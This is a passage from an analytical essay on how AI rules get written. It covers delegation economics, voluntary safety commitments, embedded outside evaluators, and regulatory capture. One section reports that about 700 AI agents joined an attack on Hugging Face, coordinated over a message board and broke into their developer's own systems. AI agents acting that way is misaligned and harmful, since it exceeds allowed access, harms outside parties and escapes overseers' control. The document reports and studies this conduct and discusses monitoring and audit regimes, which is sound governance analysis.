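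Others could also set a minimum and let the company draft freely above it. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces this line of research to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work, which identified a trade-off: freedom lets an expert use his knowledge but also lets him steer the decision toward what he wants. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proved that, under the assumptions used here, no other binding arrangement does better than a single well-placed limit. The expert in that paper wants a higher number than the decision-maker does, so the limit is a ceiling of 1-b. For a company that wants a lower number, it becomes a floor of b.

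With b = 0.3, the floor is seven weeks. When the right wait is more than ten weeks, Larch writes three weeks too few, as it would have without the floor. When the right wait is less than ten weeks, Larch writes seven, the average of the right values in that range. The overall loss is b² - 4b³/3.

| Who writes the rule | Loss if b = 0.05 | Loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker, without advice | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
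| Rule-maker, with the company's advice | 0.0159 | 0.0833 |
| Company, freely | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Company, above a floor of b | 0.0023 | 0.054 |

Letting the company draft helps a great deal when its interests are close to the rule-maker's. A minimum standard set by others helps whether those interests are close or far apart, though only slightly when they are close.

This supports company drafting for a different reason than the argument gives. The company's knowledge goes straight into the text, so the rule-maker doesn't need to learn it. If Larch writes 8.5 weeks, a rule-maker who knows b can work out that the right figure is nine. But if Larch expected that correction, it would have written a lower number, and the rule-maker would again learn only a band. The gain depends on the rule-maker leaving the text alone, which a parliament can hardly promise to do. Dessein found that even keeping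 a veto over the expert's choice usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

### How large is the gap?

Nobody has measured b for an AI company, and it probably differs from clause to clause even within one company. Larch wants to stop thieves from copying its model about as much as the public does, but the waiting time it prefers before a release may differ from the public's by weeks. A rule-maker could reasonably let Larch draft the security clause but write the waiting-time clause itself.

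A floor also works if the rule-maker is somewhat wrong about b. If the rule-maker sets the floor for a gap of 0.3 and the true gap is 0.05, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.0107. If the rule-maker sets it for a gap of 0.05 and the true gap is 0.3, the loss is 0.0675. Both losses are lower than the loss from advice alone.

Results vary more when economists assume the decision-maker doesn't know the expert's bias. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) found that keeping control and asking for advice can be better than handing the decision over. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) found that one fixed limit for every expert is best if the decision-maker's dislike of errors rises steeply enough with the size of the error. A single limit would suit a regulator, who can't easily write a separate floor for each developer.

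In a real text, a minimum requirement is only as good as the definitions it relies on. If Larch may decide what counts as a "new model", it can exempt most of its releases, so outsiders have to write the definitions as well as the requirement.

Ball and Gao provide the strongest theoretical support for the claim that companies must draft. In their model, the expert starts out ignorant and has to spend resources to learn. Larch may not run an expensive test if the result can't change the rule. The freedom to draft gives it a reason to investigate, and under some conditions the rule-maker prefers a slightly biased expert to an unbiased one. But drafting can also affect what a company chooses to learn. According to *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who will make the decision himself learns which choice is best for him, whereas one who has to persuade somebody else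 can have reason to learn things useful to both. Larch might look for the cheapest test that regulators would accept if it were drafting, but it would have more reason to study which tests find dangers if it were advising.

For AI, the least realistic assumption in Sobel and Crawford's model is that nobody can check the advice. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their model with another family, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which experts can withhold evidence but cannot lie. If everyone knows that Larch has a test report and Larch won't show it, the rule-maker will suspect a bad result. Any company with a better result than the rule-maker suspects then has a reason to publish, which makes the companies that stay silent look even worse. This pressure fails if the rule-maker can't tell whether Larch ran the test. A duty to run tests and keep the records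 could therefore bring out facts without giving Larch a say in the wording of the rules.

*Accept or Reject* concludes that a decision-maker who has some private information and must accept or reject a project does better by asking for advice than by delegating the decision or requiring a unanimous vote. Each source of facts that rule-makers have independently of companies therefore weakens the case for letting companies draft the rules.

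### What companies write when anyone may comment

American agencies planning a rule usually have to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them, so companies can supply facts without drafting the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined how much evidence companies and others supplied in 40 AI proceedings at ten federal agencies. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates, mass campaigns and anything under two pages.

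The researchers used a language model to extract the sources cited in the comments, then sorted them into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites. About four in five of the extracted citations were correct when checked against comments they had marked by hand. They then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length and for organisations that had commented more than once.

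Businesses submitted the most comments, 709, but only individuals cited sources less. At equal length, comments from civil society, universities, governments and trade associations had between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, and civil-society groups at more than three times. Businesses most often cited websites.

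The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did. About half of the business comments cited the business's own work, but that share was not reliably higher than for other groups. Just 38 organisations made more than half of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil-society groups, compared with ten businesses. When businesses cited their own research, however, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

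Tran and colleagues find little sign that companies use public comments alone to capture regulators by controlling the information they see. They add that companies have other channels, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress. The data also support the narrower claim that outsiders can supply much of the published evidence needed for a rule, and on this measure they supply more of it than businesses do.

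But the expertise argument is about unpublished facts, which a count of citations can easily miss. If Larch writes that its last tests took five weeks, it cites nothing but still tells the agency something no university could. The study's "business" category also covers every kind of firm that commented, not just AI developers. The business comments may have been thin because the firms had little to add, or because they held back when they had no part in the drafting. Finding out which would require comparing the same firms as commenters and as drafters, which the study doesn't do. It also doesn't show whether any of the citations influenced an agency.

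### Other sources of facts

Rivals can contradict a company. If Larch claims to need five weeks for its tests, a competitor that finishes in three has good reason to say so. But rivals won't correct a bias they share, and most developers would like a shorter wait. Testing firms have the opposite bias because longer tests earn them more, so a rule-maker would learn more by hearing from both developers and testing firms.

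Government institutes can run tests themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute examines frontier models, some before release. Its staff aren't paid by the developers but depend on them for early access to the models.

Former employees and whistleblowers know where to look, although their knowledge goes out of date and confidentiality agreements may keep them quiet. Their facts are more useful than their general opinions. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, complained to a reporter after the Hugging Face attack that a corner shop faces more safety bureaucracy than OpenAI does. He may well be right, but an outsider could make the same comparison.

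Governments can also compel disclosure. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI the week the company published its account of the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A subpoena doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, but investigators usually send one after something has gone wrong, and they have to know what to ask for. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress, told the reporter who also spoke to Kokotajlo that he believed the attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because no law required companies to report such incidents. He wants the law to require it.

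### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much independent evaluators can learn, and on what conditions. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. From these they established that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

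OpenAI at first invited the investigators for two days. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that their data were incomplete, OpenAI asked them back and gave them a far broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators got more information by stating in writing what was missing, although they had no power over OpenAI and OpenAI gained no say over any rule.

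The outsiders also learned things that the company had not yet worked out. OpenAI was still investigating when they arrived, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that their assessment informed the company's analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) credits METR and Redwood with new details about the message board.

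Still, OpenAI decided what they could examine. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also barred its own researchers from using, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. The agreement covered seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. Redwood Research notes that the agreement left out the agents' use of such message boards during training since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

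OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from what METR flagged in the text.

The three investigators also could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the model's analysis "very credulous". The investigators caught some of its errors and expect they missed others.

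METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Its dependence on access is harder to avoid. METR says in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. It says this affected its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A checker that needs to be invited back therefore has a small b of its own in the model.

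So it is too strong to claim that companies share facts only if they help to draft. OpenAI shared a great deal without drafting anything. It withheld some files, but there is no reason to think it would have shared them if it had been on a drafting committee. The investigators needed more time and the right to search for themselves, and a law could give them both.

For now, outside assessors need a company's consent to get access. METR has since begun to investigate incidents at Anthropic, which also has considerable control over what outsiders see, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let in METR and three other assessors, two months after Altman pledged to embed outside evaluators with employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points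 out that the terms fall short of that pledge. OpenAI can withhold information from one of the assessors, Apollo Research, for security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo may question.

Apollo did obtain one useful condition, described in its announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, so readers will at least know where OpenAI declined.

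## What a company's voluntary promise is worth

Assessors now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic because the two companies promised to let them in. Such a promise is credible when breaking it would leave the company worse off than keeping it, or when only a company that meant to keep it would have made it.

Suppose Larch promises not to release any new model until an outside laboratory has tested it. Waiting for the results costs Larch $10 million in sales. Larch would lose customers worth $40 million if everyone knew it had broken its promise, but outsiders may never find out that it skipped the test, and Larch can argue that the release was only an update. If there is a 40% chance that somebody notices and a 50% chance that the promise's wording rules out Larch's argument, the expected cost of breaking the promise is 0.4 × 0.5 × $40 million, or $8 million. That is less than the $10 million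 cost of waiting, so Larch does better by breaking the promise.

A sharper definition of "new model" might raise the first chance to 90%. The expected cost of breaking the promise would then be $14.4 million, and Larch would wait. But if rivals stopped testing and took Larch's customers during the wait, keeping the promise might cost $20 million, and Larch would break it even though its wording hadn't changed.

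A promise can also be credible as a signal. Suppose that signing a safety pledge earns any developer $15 million in goodwill, and that complying would cost a careful developer an extra $5 million and a careless one an extra $30 million. If somebody checks compliance, only the careful developer gains by signing, so outsiders can infer that a developer that signs is careful. If nobody checks, the careless developer also signs, spends nothing and keeps the goodwill.

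The worth of a company's promise depends on whether the text is precise enough to make a breach clear, whether outsiders would see the breach, and whether the company would face consequences for it. The chances of these three things multiply, so a promise that fails badly on one count is worth little even if it does well on the other two.

### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to guard their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The remaining commitments were to mark AI-generated sound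 and images, report what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the wording into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, so trained readers with the same documents often could not tell whether a company had kept its word.

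The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 out of 30 points, Anthropic came second with 24, and Apple came last with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, took the top six places.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. That average overstates their performance, because half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The other half still averaged 84%, higher than the result for any other commitment. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models.

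The companies did worst on protecting their model weights. The study's summary gives an average score of 17% for this commitment, while its detailed results give 23%, because Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets no points in the summary and full marks in the detailed results. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing that earned a point. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and no company met the promise to help citizens understand the technology.

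A score based on public documents can be too low or too high. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Apple, for example, may have done more than it disclosed. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it, which can make a score too high. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

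Nor can the scores show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing early was a weak signal of which companies were careful, and it may have had little effect on how they behaved. (It was weak because Inflection AI also signed in July and scored 37%.)

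The July text also covered only models more powerful than any on the market at the time, so a company could have released any other model untested without breaking its promise.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few others joined later. Each company promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework explaining how it would find and manage catastrophic risks from its models. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

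Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the Seoul summit. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), twelve companies had one by December 2025. The other nine were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI, whose final version came out in August 2025, half a year late. Six companies that signed in Seoul had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung also signed but appear in neither group.

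A promise to publish a document is precise, and anyone with a web browser can check whether the company kept it. Six companies still broke that promise, most likely because doing so had almost no consequences for them.

Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, also scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The table shows these scores beside the White House results for companies that made both sets of promises.

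| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| Inflection AI | 37% | None published |

The companies rank in much the same order in both columns. This might mean that some companies take their promises more seriously in general, but it might also reflect the size of their policy staffs, because both studies score documents and a company with a large policy staff will score well on those.

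The frameworks' scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, and aviation has had decades to develop its safety rules. It may be fairer to compare each framework with what rivals had already written. A company that copied the best clause on each point from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median, so the difficulty of the subject can't explain all the weak clauses.

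Many of the lost points were for wording that leaves the company free to do as it likes. Ten of the twelve companies got at least half marks for specifying who decides whether a model goes ahead, but none scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside reviewers publish without interference.

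xAI's framework shows how a text can become harder to break. The company's draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests were above the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published the next month, had no such thresholds. xAI may have had a technical reason for removing them, but afterwards outsiders had nothing to compare the results with. It had also released Grok 4 without the usual document describing a model's tests, despite a commitment to share them.

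Other raters rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind. But AI Lab Watch, which counts research and conduct as well as the framework, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain one of the strongest promises in the industry. In 2023, the company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would stop if a model reached a set level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready.

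The promise changed the company's conduct for a while. To meet its own standard for models that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and it switched them on in May 2025. It also reported small breaches of the policy. According to its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in 2024 that one round of tests had come three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse.

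On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The longer argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) runs like this:

1. The danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do.
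2. If one careful developer paused while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.
3. So a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe.
4. So Anthropic should not promise one unconditionally.

Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons when it announced the change. Tests had not shown clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level, which weakened the case for asking others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security good enough to keep out the most capable state hackers.

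The argument depends most on its second premise, that Anthropic does more good by working at the frontier than harm by adding to the race. Anthropic is poorly placed to judge that about itself. The premise also assumes that a pause would not lead anyone else to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research centre GovAI, argue that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have spurred others to act. Any developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The argument therefore supports a law that binds every developer better than it supports leaving each one free to choose. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation.

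The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to any case where a competitor was about to pass a danger level without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the pledge was firm. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause.

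Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe, or if all its competitors can make such a case and it can't. Anthropic judges for itself whether either condition applies. It still promises unconditionally to keep its existing protections. In April it added a reminder that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this isn't a promise, since Anthropic would have that freedom without any policy.

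In return, the company now publishes a risk report every three to six months and grades itself against a published list of safety goals. The reports also cover models it uses only internally, if they pose significant extra risks. Outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. But since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic from outside its board, has been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewer.

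Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, because they think an honest statement is better than a pledge the company would not have kept. They also point out that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a danger level, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They have a point, but accepting it means admitting that the promise was weak. The most admired promise in the industry lasted about two and a half years, and the company withdrew it when it expected keeping it to become expensive, before the situation it was written for had arisen.

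### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 six chief executives and other leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

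1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

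Most of the signatories are promising more than they had before. According to the December 2025 scores, the frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA had nothing on internal audit, and those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had almost nothing on outside audit. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step, and it will be one if all six companies build the four layers.

It is hard to say what would count as a breach, though. The accord, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), requires "robust" controls and has an auditor check whether they are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so an auditor could approve a weak control that works as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing, so each of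 the six companies may pass a different test.

Outsiders would also find it hard to detect a breach, because the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, but the accord creates no legal duty. The signatories do accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

Critics quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compare the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to protect everyone from a financial crisis. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked who would pay the evaluators. In November, under a headline about a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors. The question is fair, but any answer she offers deserves a close look, because she runs an audit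 firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules about who may do them.

Even a good auditor is also limited in what they can find. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem gets worse as researchers move from single models to groups of agents. A company could therefore comply fully with the accord and still release a dangerous system.

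Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to bring in outsiders, have taken the clearest action since the signing. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and three of them are planning their own standards authority.

### Evaluators inside the building

Amodei pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman quickly said that OpenAI would do the same. The pledge was popular before either company had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see, or whether they could publish what they saw.

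The last point proved the hardest. In October Reuters learned that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Days later Anthropic announced terms for METR that were better than those demands had suggested. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have desks and company computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged papers or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction.

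Ten months earlier, no company's framework contained a promise not to interfere with outside findings. Anthropic has now made one that METR can test, and METR can tell the public if the company breaks it. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. That may be because the pledge had made the negotiations newsworthy, in which case the promise had an effect even before the company kept it.

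The other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and that the two have run a joint business group since a deal in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a laboratory should be embedded there, a standard that would exclude Accenture.

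OpenAI took longer, and its November 2026 agreements fell short of what Altman had pledged. In October it had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't yet tell who is right. But embedded evaluators learn much of what they know by talking to staff, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to them. If staff are afraid, evaluators could learn less than they should even if OpenAI honours every term of its agreements.

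### Responsible Care

AI companies' promises are too recent for anyone to have measured whether they reduce harm, but researchers have been able to measure this for the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with a programme called Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. At first, members did not need an outsider to certify that they followed the codes, and the association did not publish the names of those that fell short.

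American law had meanwhile begun to require factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners belonged to the programme, so researchers could compare members with other firms. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox did so and found no sign that the programme had helped. If anything, members had improved more slowly than other chemical firms. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for differences between the plants that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%.

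A likely reason, as in the example of the unchecked pledge, is that membership improved a firm's reputation whatever the firm did. The programme therefore attracted firms that needed a better reputation, and they could then make less effort to reduce emissions. But in a companion study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that members' plants had fewer accidents. It makes sense that a voluntary programme would work better against explosions than emissions, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while the neighbours breathe the emissions.

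From 2005 the association required its members to be certified by outside auditors, which made it harder to belong while ignoring the codes. These studies use earlier data, so their findings apply only to the programme before certification. But the auditors certify a firm's procedures for handling risks, and a firm can follow those procedures without reducing its emissions. Anthropic's policy has a similar limit, because the outside review the company commissions about once a year covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

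The chemical case suggests that AI audits should measure results wherever they can, such as how many break-ins a company's agents attempted. It also shows that the evidence is likely to come from reporting required by law. Nobody could have tested Responsible Care using only the industry's own account. Researchers could compare members with non-members only because a law made both report the same numbers.

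### Promises that turn into law

Defenders of voluntary promises can accept most of this and still argue that such promises are useful mainly because they can lead to binding rules. A company tries a practice, others copy it, and legislators later make it compulsory. Anthropic cites its own policy as an example. Within a few months of its publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies, and California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice then required developers to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but Williams and Freund, who criticise the company elsewhere, agree that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for these laws.

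A practice that one company has tried is also useful evidence in a debate about a law. When Anthropic reports that it could run its filters against weapons requests at a reasonable cost, a rival will find it harder to tell a legislature that such filters are impractical. This evidence comes more from running the filters than from promising to run them, so it will remain useful even if Anthropic withdraws the promise.

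But a promise can also delay a law. Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and indicated that he would let them continue policing themselves. The companies that made the 2023 commitments said they would keep them until regulation covered the same issues. More than three years later, no federal law does, and Anthropic complains that government has moved slowly.

A law based on company practice may also reproduce its weaknesses. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so breaking a voluntary commitment can now bring a legal penalty. But Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A developer that wrote that it "will" stop under stated conditions now risks a fine that it could largely have avoided by writing that it "may consider" stopping.

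## Capture, and the case for shutting an industry out

A developer that writes "may consider" instead of "will" in its safety framework gets more freedom under SB 53. That alone doesn't show that developers captured the law, meaning that they turned it from the public interest towards their own. A critic would have to show that the public needed a firmer law and didn't get one because of the developers' efforts.

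People often use the word "capture" for things that only resemble it. Larch's evidence about late changes to its model influenced the rule for the better. Suppose Larch also convinces a sceptical official that a two-week wait is as safe as a five-week one, using evidence that she checks herself. That is persuasion, and the evidence would be just as good if it came from a university. If she already favoured two weeks before Larch approached her, the two agree. If she writes a useless rule with no help from anyone, she has governed badly without being captured.

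In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. They consider some industry participation inevitable and even desirable, because regulators need the industry's expertise.

Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. Officials can come to see things as the industry does, and executives can sincerely believe that what helps their company helps everyone.

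### Why three companies can beat a hundred million people

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He concluded that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). In his account, industries want things only the state can give, such as a licensing rule that keeps out competitors, while politicians want votes and money. The two sides can trade, and the people who bear the cost often don't notice.

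Suppose a clause would exempt updates from outside testing. It would save Larch and two rival developers $30 million a year each, or $90 million in total. The extra accidents would cost 100 million users $3 a year each, or $300 million in total. So the clause would leave society $210 million a year worse off.

Larch's lobbyists think that a $5 million campaign would raise the clause's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That increase is worth $6 million to Larch in the first year alone, so Larch pays for the campaign even if its rivals contribute nothing. A user could spend an evening writing to her representative, but she would do it to save $3, and her letter probably wouldn't decide the matter. If every user gave ten cents, they would have $10 million, twice Larch's budget. But each would be better off letting the others pay, and most have never heard of the clause.

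The theory explains why companies have an advantage, but they don't always win. California and New York have passed AI safety laws. Costs are also rarely spread as evenly as in the example. A parent whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot has far more than $3 at stake, and some of the parents in New Orleans had become full-time campaigners.

Stigler was mostly thinking of industries that wanted more regulation to keep rivals out, whereas Larch wants less. Later research covers both cases. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were worried about weak rules or none at all, and only three interviews touched on using AI rules against competitors.

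### What a critic has to prove

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, an economic historian, set a higher standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), because they thought that people made the accusation too easily. A critic has to provide:

1. An account of what the public interest required, which others can challenge.
2. Evidence that the rule moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
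3. Evidence that the industry tried to cause this move and that its actions plausibly did.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule at all, from weak capture, where the industry has damaged a rule that still does more good than harm. This distinction matters when deciding whether to shut companies out, because if a rule depends on the companies' knowledge, a weakly captured rule may still be better than what outsiders could write alone.

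For AI, even the first part, defining the public interest, is difficult. When Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what regulation should achieve, they heard 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but people also mentioned innovation, privacy and legal certainty. People with different goals can disagree about whether a clause that gives up a little safety for more competition serves the public interest. Critics should therefore say what they think the public interest requires before they look at which company got what it wanted.

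### The channels of influence

Wei and colleagues carried out their interviews in January and February 2024, so their study is an early one. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most, so the tallies reflect what people outside those companies considered important. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

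Agenda-setting, or influence over which questions get asked, came up in 15 interviews. Companies tell officials that regulation would make America lose a race with China, or that officials must choose between safety and innovation. Companies can also set the agenda by acting first. One interviewee said voluntary policies such as Anthropic's "essentially set the agenda for regulation", and several laws now require similar frameworks. Another said companies like to argue over technical details because they have the figures and officials don't. Campaign groups that understand discrimination but not benchmarks then have little to add.

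Advocacy, which includes lobbying, private meetings and dinners, came up in thirteen interviews. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. OpenAI reported to Congress that it spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024.

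These registers show who paid and roughly what the subject was, but little about what anyone asked for. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which a spending total can't reveal. Lobbying totals also leave out election money. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have put tens of millions of dollars into a political fund to promote policies that suit the industry.

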